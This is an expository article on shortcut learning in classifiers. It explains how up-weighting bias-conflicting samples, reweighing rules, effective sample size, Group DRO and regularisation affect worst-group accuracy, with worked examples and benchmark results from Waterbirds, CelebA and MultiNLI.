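# Up-weighting training samples that break a correlation between label and bias, and finding out which biases a model has learned

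## Correlated cues and the samples that break the correlation

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. It learns from training samples, which are inputs that already carry the correct label. In these samples, several properties of the input usually correlate with the label, and the model may rely on one that has nothing to do with the task. Most photographs of cows, for instance, also show grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper adds that much larger data sets have not eliminated the problem.

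One remedy is to give more weight in training to the rare samples that go against the pattern, here the cows on beaches. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists several names for the problem: "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour". The last comes from a horse that seemed to understand language but was reacting to its questioners' faces.

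### A data set of colours and shapes

The problem is easiest to see in an artificial data set. Each picture contains one circle, triangle or square, coloured red, green or blue, and the label is the shape. Nearly all the training pictures lie on the diagonal of the grid below, where each colour has its own shape. The test set has the same number of pictures from each of the nine cells. The numbers in the grid are for an imaginary training set of 1,200 pictures.

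| | Circle | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 396 | 2 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 396 | 2 |
| Blue | 2 | 2 | 396 |

A *cue* is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label. Colour and shape are cues here, as are size and background if they vary. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that cues belong to the data, not the model. The *task cue* is the cue people want the model to use, which here is shape. A *bias cue*, here colour, is correlated with the label in training but should not decide the prediction. A *bias label* is an annotation that records the bias cue's value for a given sample, such as "red".

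*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls a sample *bias-aligned* if a rule based only on the bias cue classifies it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if such a rule gets it wrong. The grid has 1,188 bias-aligned samples and 12 bias-conflicting ones. Other writers call these on-diagonal and off-diagonal samples, or typical and atypical ones.

All samples that share one combination of label and bias-cue value form a *group*, so the example has nine groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Suppose a model uses only colour and calls every red object a circle, every green one a triangle and every blue one a square. It is right on 99% of the training pictures, but on the test set it is right in only three of the nine groups, or 33%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

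*Ordinary training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to make the average loss small. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label. With a weight w for each sample, the quantity to minimise over n samples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where x is the input and y its label. Ordinary training sets every weight to one. *Up-weighting* means multiplying the loss of some samples by a factor above one, or drawing those samples more often during training.

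### Why a perfect diagonal leaves the task open

Without the 12 bias-conflicting pictures, a model that goes by colour and a model that goes by shape both reach 100% on the training set, so the training set favours neither. Mucsányi and colleagues call a setting *underspecified* when several cues each allow perfect accuracy on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the word more broadly, for any training procedure that could return many different models with about equally good results on held-out data of the same kind. Developers usually check a model on samples set aside from the original collection. Here those samples lie on the diagonal too, so the check cannot separate the two models. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting values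 and other chance elements of training, could produce models that passed the usual check equally well but behaved differently on harder tests.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) argues that training on the diagonal can produce either a model that classifies by colour or one that classifies by shape. Some of the parameter settings that fit the diagonal perfectly classify all nine cells by colour, and others classify all nine by shape. The two sets don't overlap, because a red square would need two different answers. The paper also shows that if each cue has L possible values, a model that follows one cue perfectly scores exactly 1/L on a balanced test of any other, so someone who chose the task after training could always choose a cue that the model ignores. With three values per cue, 1/L is the 33% above.

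*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates the general result that no algorithm can identify the shortcut without side information, because two causal accounts can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable. Mucsányi and colleagues complain that conference papers still often claim to have solved the problem from a diagonal set, usually by relying on a hidden assumption about the task.

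Besides underspecification, a model can come to use a bias cue because the cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the images did not show. If so, the marks carried real information about the diagnosis, and the most accurate model for that data would have to use them. In the colour-and-shape set, by contrast, a model can ignore the bias cue without losing accuracy, because shape alone is enough to predict every label.

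### The pull of simpler cues

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to pick up simple cues before complicated ones when both would do. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on diagonal sets, in which every cue predicted the label equally well, and the networks repeatedly favoured some cues, colour above all. They explain this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. In their account, far more parameter settings correspond to simple functions than to complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. Nam and colleagues showed with coloured digits that the harm a correlation does depends on which cue is the bias cue. When 99% of the training samples were bias-aligned, a network trained to name the digit got 50% on a balanced test, against 96% after training on unbiased data. When they swapped the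 roles and trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the bias cue, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. A *learned bias* is thus a bias cue that a particular trained model relies on, which is narrower than a correlation in the data. Simplicity does not explain every case, since Steinmann and colleagues cite one where models took up a bias cue that was no easier to learn than the task cue.

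### What a few conflicting samples add

With the 12 pictures back in the training set, the colour rule makes 12 mistakes and the shape rule makes none, so the data favour shape. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, it can be enough for 1% of samples or even fewer to break the correlation, if bias labels are available. Those labels make such samples easy to find, because their colour doesn't match the usual one for their shape.

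Ordinary training may not use the information even when it is present. Nam and colleagues varied the share of bias-conflicting samples among their coloured digits and measured the accuracy of ordinary training on a balanced test set. Accuracy was 78% when 5% of the training samples were bias-conflicting, 62% at 2%, 50% at 1% and 35% at 0.5%. Twelve pictures in 1,200 contribute little to the average loss. Steinmann and colleagues note that a large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one and keep the colour rule for everything else. Up-weighting is meant to make those few mistakes add enough to the loss to change the rule.

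Conflicting samples distinguish only between cues that predict different labels for them. If all the circles in the example were small and all the squares large, including the 12 exceptions, the data would rule out colour but could not distinguish shape from size. More exceptions of the same sort would not help, because only a large circle or a small square would separate the two.

The labels on the conflicting samples also depend on a human decision. A red square is labelled "square" because somebody wanted to classify shapes. If they had wanted to classify colours, it would be labelled "red", and shape would be the bias cue. Mucsányi and colleagues say that tasks "are not inherent to the data; they are always defined by humans". Steinmann and colleagues give the example of sorting birds. The water behind a duck is a distraction when sorting by looks, but when sorting by habitat it is the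 evidence, and the plumage is the distraction. In lending, the choice is partly moral. Even if ethnicity or disability helps to predict default in some set of past loans, people can decide that a model must not use it. An algorithm can measure how strongly a cue correlates with the label, but that measurement does not determine whether the model should use the cue.

### The test beds

Most experiments on up-weighting and related methods use a small number of image collections.

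- Waterbirds is the work of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. The label is waterbird or landbird, and in the training set 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.
- CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, from which Sagawa and colleagues took hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the bias cue. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
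- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits to which researchers have added a colour that usually matches the digit. The label is the digit, and experimenters choose how many samples have a colour that does not match.
- UrbanCars comes from Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, who pasted a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a city or country background. The label is the type of car, urban or country, and each of the two bias cues matches it 95% of the time independently of the other, which makes eight groups.
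- COCO is a set of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected, with 2.5 million labelled objects in them. Nobody planted a bias cue in it, so whatever correlations it has come from what people photograph together and from the way the team searched for images, often by pairs such as "dog + car".

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group in the two most common of these.

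| Data set | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blonde woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
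| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Waterbirds is much like the grid of colours and shapes, because a rule based on the background alone gets 95% of the training images right. CelebA resembles the grid less. Its largest group is dark-haired women, and a rule that called every woman blonde and every man dark-haired would be right only 55% of the time. In CelebA, gender is useful only in combination with other cues, and the problem is concentrated in one combination of gender and hair colour.

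Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so the rare groups hardly affect them. Small groups make worst-group accuracy imprecise. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, and a gap of two or three points between methods in a single run is little evidence of a real difference.

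Worst-group accuracy is also less informative when there is more than one bias cue. In UrbanCars, the worst group will usually be one where the background and the second object both conflict with the label. Such images make up 0.25% of the training set, and low accuracy on them does not show which cue caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore report separate accuracy drops for an unusual background, an unusual object, and both at once.

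Researchers still use these datasets, although all these limits are familiar. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, including a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Alavi uses Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses UrbanCars to study background and object cues separately.

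Of the datasets, COCO is the hardest to divide into a simple grid of labels and biases. Its images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, and any of them could serve as a cue for any other. When the bias cue isn't known, one can look for candidates using the *co-occurrence count*, the number of training samples in which two labelled things appear together. A high count shows that a correlation exists, but doesn't show that a model has learned it. Up-weighting therefore requires deciding both which samples to treat as bias-conflicting and how much weight to give them.

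## Computing the weights when bias labels are known

When every training sample has a bias label, the main decision left is how much extra weight to give the bias-conflicting ones. The usual approach is *importance weighting*, which makes the training set stand in for a different distribution of samples. Let P(y, b) be the share of training samples with label y and bias-cue value b, and let Q(y, b) be the share that this group ought to have. Each sample in the group then gets the weight

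$$w(y,b)=\frac{Q(y,b)}{P(y,b)}$$

Each group's weight is its share of the target distribution Q divided by its share of the training data, so a group that makes up 2% of the training data and 20% of Q gets a weight of ten. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) restate the result that, with these weights, the expected weighted loss on the training distribution equals the expected unweighted loss on Q, provided that every group in Q also occurs in training. The rules below differ only in their choice of Q.

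### Three target distributions

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train classifiers on records such as past hiring decisions without reproducing the discrimination in them. Their rule, which they call "reweighing", is

$$w=\frac{P(y)\,P(b)}{P(y,b)}$$

The numerator is the share the group would have if label and bias cue were independent. In the paper's example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and the employers accept four of the men and two of the women. An accepted woman gets the weight 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, a rejected woman 0.67, an accepted man 0.75 and a rejected man 2. After weighting, each sex has three acceptances and two rejections, and the overall acceptance rate stays at 60%. The method uses each person's sex to compute the weights, but the trained classifier doesn't need it to make predictions.

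Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, use the weight 1/P(y|b), where P(y|b) is the share of label y among samples with bias-cue value b. The expected loss of ordinary training is an average over values of b and, within each value, over labels with probability P(y|b). The correlation between label and bias enters through P(y|b), so dividing by P(y|b) removes it. Every label then has the same total weight within each value of b, while b keeps its original distribution. The reweighing weight, P(y)P(b)/P(y,b), equals P(y)/P(y|b), so the two rules differ only by the factor P(y).

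Do and colleagues connect their rule to inverse probability weighting, a method for estimating the effect of a treatment from records in which another factor influenced who received it. It weights each record by the inverse of the probability of the treatment given that factor. In the classifier, the property that defines the class corresponds to the treatment, and the bias cue corresponds to the other factor.

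*Inverse group frequency* gives every group the same total weight. With G groups, each sample's weight is 1/(G·P(y,b)). *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) still uses this rule as one part of a newer method. The paper considers data with C equally common labels and C bias-cue values, where a share ρ of the samples is bias-aligned. A bias-aligned sample then gets a weight of 1/(Cρ), and a bias-conflicting one gets (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). In the grid of colours and shapes, C is 3 and ρ is 0.99, so the weights are 0.34 and 66.7. The other two rules give the same weights there, after rescaling to an average of one, because all the shapes are equally common and so are all the colours.

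### A worked example with faces

Mucsányi and colleagues describe an imaginary set of celebrity photographs in which the label is gender and the bias cue is hair colour, the reverse of the usual CelebA task. Half the photographs show blonde women, 40% dark-haired men, 3% blond men and 7% dark-haired women, so 57% show women and 53% show people with blond hair.

If gender and hair colour were independent, blond men would make up 0.43 × 0.53 = 22.8% of the photographs. They make up 3%, so reweighing gives each of them a weight of 7.60. The table lists all the weights. Those for 1/P(y|b) are divided by two so that they also average one.

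| Group | Share of data | Reweighing | 1/P(y\|b), rescaled | Equal group mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde women | 50% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dark-haired men | 40% | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Blond men | 3% | 7.60 | 8.83 | 8.33 |
| Dark-haired women | 7% | 3.83 | 3.36 | 3.57 |

Multiplying each weight by the group's share gives the distribution that the weighted data simulate.

| Group | Reweighing | 1/P(y\|b) | Equal group mass |
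|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde women | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25% |
| Dark-haired men | 20.2% | 23.5% | 25% |
| Blond men | 22.8% | 26.5% | 25% |
| Dark-haired women | 26.8% | 23.5% | 25% |

Reweighing keeps women at 57% of the total weight. The rule 1/P(y|b) splits the weight for each hair colour evenly between men and women but keeps blond hair at 53% of the total. A model that guesses gender from hair colour alone is right on 90% of the data before weighting and 50.4% after reweighing, compared with 57% for a model that calls everyone a woman.

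The three sets of weights are close here because men and women are almost equally common. They differ more when one label is rare, as in the real CelebA task, where the label is hair colour and only 15% of the training faces are blond. Reweighing gives a blond man a weight of 7.3, while inverse group frequency gives him 29.3, because the latter also compensates for how rare blond people are overall.

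All three targets remove the correlation between label and bias, which is a mistake if that correlation is real and useful. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighing on simulated medical data with accurate labels. In one setting, a minority group made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. With reweighing, a logistic regression missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the two groups' shares of missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it did not reveal the harm to the minority.

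Reweighing pulls each group's predicted risk towards the rate in the whole population. That rate is closer to the larger group's own rate, so the smaller group's predictions move further. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the same pull could have corrected an error if the records had missed many of a group's true cases.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a data set behave like a smaller one. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that would estimate an average with the same variance:

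$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*balance* (2023), a paper about software for adjusting survey samples, shows that the weighted mean of independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², compared with σ²/n for the plain mean. When the weights average one, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight.

For the faces under reweighing, the mean squared weight is

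$$0.50(0.60)^2+0.40(0.51)^2+0.03(7.60)^2+0.07(3.83)^2\approx 3.04$$

The effective sample size is therefore 1/3.04, or about 33% of the data, so 10,000 weighted photographs give averages about as precise as 3,300 equally weighted ones. The variance is three times as large as with equal weights, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large. Blond men account for 1.73 of the 3.04, although they are 3% of the data. The other two rules give slightly smaller effective sample sizes, 29% for 1/P(y|b) and 31% for equal group mass. In the grid of colours and shapes, where 12 pictures carry two-thirds of the total weight, the effective sample size is 27 out of 1,200.

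These figures are a rough guide to what happens in training. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the exact value depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weighted samples can work well for one estimate and be disastrous for another. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also warns that formulas based on the weights alone may be substantially wrong.

The loss of precision means that the weights which exactly reproduce the target are usually not the best ones for a finite data set. Holstege and colleagues show this for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercept, the constant term. Let p_train be the rare group's share of the training data, p_target its share of the target, and p the share that the weights simulate. With noise variance σ², d features and n samples, the variance part of the expected error is

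$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{p^2}{p_{\text{train}}}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\right]\frac{d+1}{n}$$

The bracket is the mean squared weight again, so the error from variance grows as the effective sample size shrinks. The bias part, which comes from fitting the wrong mixture of groups, is smallest at p = p_target. The best compromise is

$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{target}}+\kappa\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}$$

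where Δ is the difference between the two intercepts. Suppose the rare group is 10% of the training data and 50% of the target, with 99 features and with σ² and Δ both equal to one. The best simulated share is then about 46% with 10,000 samples but only 29% with 1,000. For neural networks there is no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues tune the group weights on held-out data. They retrained only the last layer of each network, and both average and worst-group accuracy generally improved, most of all when the data set or its rare groups were small.

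### Weighting the loss or resampling

For learning algorithms that cannot take weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling the training data, using the weights to set how often each sample is drawn. In their example, groups of 8, 12, 12 and 8 people all become groups of 10 by duplicating some people and dropping others. They also tried duplicating and dropping the people nearest the classifier's decision boundary, on the theory that discrimination affects borderline cases most.

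Loss weighting and resampling have the same expected gradient, so on average they move the parameters in the same direction. But they behave differently under stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one sample or a small batch. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) illustrates this with a one-parameter model that has two values where training can settle. The better value depends on a group that makes up 10% of the data but 60% of the target distribution, so the group's samples get a loss weight of 6.

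With their learning rate of 0.5, nine in ten steps near that point sample the common group and leave the parameter unchanged. The tenth samples the rare group, and its sixfold gradient moves the parameter past the resting point to twice its previous distance on the other side. The parameter soon leaves the area and settles at the worse point. Under resampling, six in ten steps sample the rare group, each with an ordinary gradient that halves the distance, so the parameter stays near the resting point. A smaller learning rate would stabilize the weighted version but slow down the rest of training.

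Do and colleagues found the opposite in their image experiments, where loss weighting often did better than resampling. They attributed this to diversity, because resampling repeats the rare images and leaves out many of the common ones. But they had to limit the weights by capping them and rescaling them so that the largest was 10. The best version also began with equal weights and moved gradually to the final ones. Without this gradual start, the many bias-aligned samples had such small weights that the network was slow to learn from them. The two results suggest that loss weighting is competitive when the largest weights are small enough for the learning rate, and that resampling is safer otherwise.

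Resampling does not remove the limit on effective sample size, because a second copy of a blond man's photo adds no new information about blond men. Dropping samples from the common groups until all groups are equal in size wastes even more data. With 10,000 faces, it would keep 300 from each group, or 12% of the data.

### Group DRO

All the weights so far depend on how large the groups are. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) sets them by how badly the model is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues start from the set of all possible mixtures of the groups and look for the model whose loss on the worst mixture is as small as possible. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

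$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where n_g is the number of samples in group g.

A simple way to pursue this would be to compute every group's loss, train only on the worst group for one step, and repeat. Sagawa and colleagues use a smoother procedure, which they found more stable. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to one. Each round has four steps:

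1. Choose a group g at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a sample from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that sample and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the model with the new weight, θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, where η_θ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss.

Suppose the four groups of faces start with weights of 0.25 and η_q is 0.1. An image of a blond man with a loss of 2 multiplies his group's weight by e^0.2, or 1.22, and after step 3 the weight is 0.29. An image of a blonde woman with a loss of 0.1 would have multiplied her group's weight by only 1.01. If blond men kept a loss of 2 and the other groups a loss of 0.1, blond men would have 94% of the weight after twenty draws from each group. In practice, their loss falls as the model trains on them, and another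 group's weight starts to catch up.

The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T when the loss is convex, which means training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

They compared Group DRO with ordinary training and with inverse group frequency, which they applied by drawing every group equally often. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The bias cue there is a negation such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Because the effect of weights can fade in large networks, they also tuned the settings that keep a network from fitting its training data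 perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Inverse group frequency | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights brought most of the improvement, and Group DRO's lead over them was at most about two standard errors. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think the weights overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others, since some groups are easier to fit than their size suggests. Both methods lowered average accuracy. On Waterbirds, it fell from 97.0% to 95.1% with fixed weights and to 93.5% with Group DRO.

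Training with the right fixed weights can sometimes match Group DRO. With convex losses such weights always exist, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem first. With non-convex losses they may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

Weighting groups by their loss can go wrong when a group has many incorrect labels. Its loss stays high however good the model is, so its weight keeps growing, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that the model may then severely overfit the errors. They also suggest using just two groups, bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, when there are very few conflicting samples. A low training loss on a small group is also weak evidence that the model will do well on new samples from that group. One variant of Group DRO therefore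 adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant that the developer tunes, to give small groups more weight. In one comparison on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Missing groups and unlabelled cues

Weighting cannot make up for a combination of label and bias that is missing from the training set. If there were no blond men, P(y,b) would be zero for that group and every formula above would divide by zero. Resampling would have no samples to copy, and Group DRO would have no loss to measure. A group with two or three samples gets a very large weight, and the model can memorise those samples.

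Weighting also does not correct for unlabelled cues. Every sample in a group gets the same weight, so the proportions of other features within the group stay the same. If 80% of the women in the photographs wear lipstick, whatever their hair colour, and hardly any of the men do, this is still true after weighting, and lipstick predicts gender just as well as before.

Weighting can also create a new correlation. Suppose 60% of the blond men are singers photographed on a stage, compared with 10% of everyone else. In the original data, 13% of the men and 10% of the women are on a stage, so the stage barely helps predict gender. Reweighing raises the blond share of men from 7% to 53%. By weight, more than a third of the men are then on a stage, while the women's share is still 10%.

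Labelling the second cue as well solves this but creates more, smaller groups. De Moura Matos and colleagues do this for handwritten digits on a two-coloured background, where the left colour matches the digit 99% of the time and the right colour 95%. Their formula gives a weight of about 105 to an image in which only the left colour conflicts with the digit, and 2,000 to one in which both colours do.

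## When up-weighting changes what a deep network learns

The weights in the last section change the training loss, but a deep network can end up almost the same with or without them. Most networks are large enough to classify every training sample correctly, including the bias-conflicting ones. The weights are supposed to change the trade-off between errors on one group and errors on another, and that trade-off disappears once the network makes no training errors.

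### Why the weights fade

A linear classifier computes a score θ·x and predicts +1 or −1 from the score's sign. The *margin* of a sample x with label y is m = y(θ·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is almost equal to e^(−m) when the margin is large. Data are *separable* if some θ gives every sample a positive margin. Doubling such a θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent keeps making θ longer.

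For a sample with weight w, the loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the sample's margin, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) recount a proof by Soudry and colleagues that the direction of θ converges to the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training samples. They also explain that weights can't affect this boundary because a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of a sample, and adding copies doesn't change where the samples are.

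Two training samples are enough to see the effect. Put a negative sample at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, and give the positive one a weight of 100. The score is ax + b, so the boundary is at x = −b/a. With the loss e^(−m), the quantity to minimise is 100e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−(a−b)). If gradient descent starts from a = b = 0 and takes very small steps, the solution is

$$e^{a+b}=1+200t,\qquad e^{a-b}=1+2t$$

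where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| t | a | b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.10 | −0.66 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.28 | −0.43 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 2.30 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.30 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 2.30 | −0.14 |

With equal weights, the boundary would stay at 0 throughout. The weight first pushes it two-thirds of the way towards the negative sample. But b levels off at half of ln 100 while a keeps growing, so the boundary drifts back to 0. The drift is slow because a grows only with the logarithm of t.

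### The same effect in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in nonlinear networks. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted the two classes rather than groups, at 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted how many test images each network classified as dogs.

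The weights had a large effect early in training, but by the end the share of "dog" predictions had no clear relation to the weights. For an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings also led to the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in random seed. The 82% somewhat overstates the agreement, because each weighting's label is a majority vote over nine seeds.

The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images wrong labels, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With BERT this took more than 100 epochs. Developers usually train it for only three or four epochs on a new task, so they may never see the effect fade.

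Three common training techniques had different effects:

- L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. With a coefficient of 0.001, the weights still influenced the final network, probably because the penalty kept the parameters from growing without limit.
- Dropout switches off random units during training but does not limit the size of the parameters. With dropout, the weights faded as before.
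- Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers. A network with it still showed an effect of the weights after 1,000 epochs, and the effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed it. They could not identify the mechanism.

Byrd and Lipton are uneasy about L2 regularisation as a remedy because it makes the strength of the weighting depend on the penalty coefficient, which is unrelated to the target distribution that determined the weights. They also found that removing images of one class changed the predictions, and that weighting the loss did not correct the resulting imbalance.

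### What weights can still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that on separable data the weights affect how fast a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin direction, but not the direction itself. After t steps, the remaining distance is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

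Here n is the number of samples, γ* is the largest margin that all the samples can have at once, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. The distribution p* is concentrated on the samples closest to the best boundary, and D_KL measures how much the weights differ from p*. Weights that emphasise these hard samples therefore speed up training.

For neural networks, Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error under the target distribution. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first counts the training samples whose margin is below a threshold, and samples that are more common in the target distribution count for more. The second grows with the difference between the training and target distributions, and shrinks with a higher threshold or more samples. Weighting can lower the bound within a finite number of training steps by increasing the margins of the samples that count most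 in the first term. The supporting experiments are small and use artificial data and a network with five hidden units.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the exponential tail of the loss, and they replace it with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for a large margin m. In the two-sample example, training then approaches the direction that minimises 100/(a+b) + 1/(a−b) for a fixed length of (a, b). In that direction, a+b is 4.64 times a−b, where 4.64 is the cube root of 100, and the boundary stays at −0.65 however long training lasts. The cube root also appears in their theory for imbalanced classes, where the right weight is roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio.

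A network was trained with the new loss on a 2% subset of CelebA that included only 33 blond men, until it classified every training image correctly. The test set had equal numbers of images from each group.

| Weights | Accuracy with the usual loss | Accuracy with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Inverse group frequency | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| The same, squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |

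The weights matter again under the new loss, but simpler methods did better. After tuning, the new loss raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%. Discarding images until all groups were the same size gave 72.1%, with a standard error of 8.6 points, and early stopping with the usual loss and ordinary weights gave 84.9%.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, has the same weakness as fixed weights, because all the group losses are close to zero if the network fits every training sample. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training under standard settings, with a much stronger L2 penalty, and with early stopping. The strong penalty had a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, instead of the usual 0.0001. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

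| Data set | Method | Standard | Strong L2 | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, Group DRO made no difference until regularisation kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy, because a network that cannot fit every sample can keep its average loss low by misclassifying the rare ones. On MultiNLI, the data set of sentence pairs, early stopping raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but a stronger L2 penalty did not help.

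### Why a larger network can do worse

If the problem comes from fitting the training data perfectly, it should be worse in larger networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weighting each training sample by the inverse of its group's frequency. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the narrowest network and below 40% for networks wide enough to fit all the training images, even though average accuracy improved with size.

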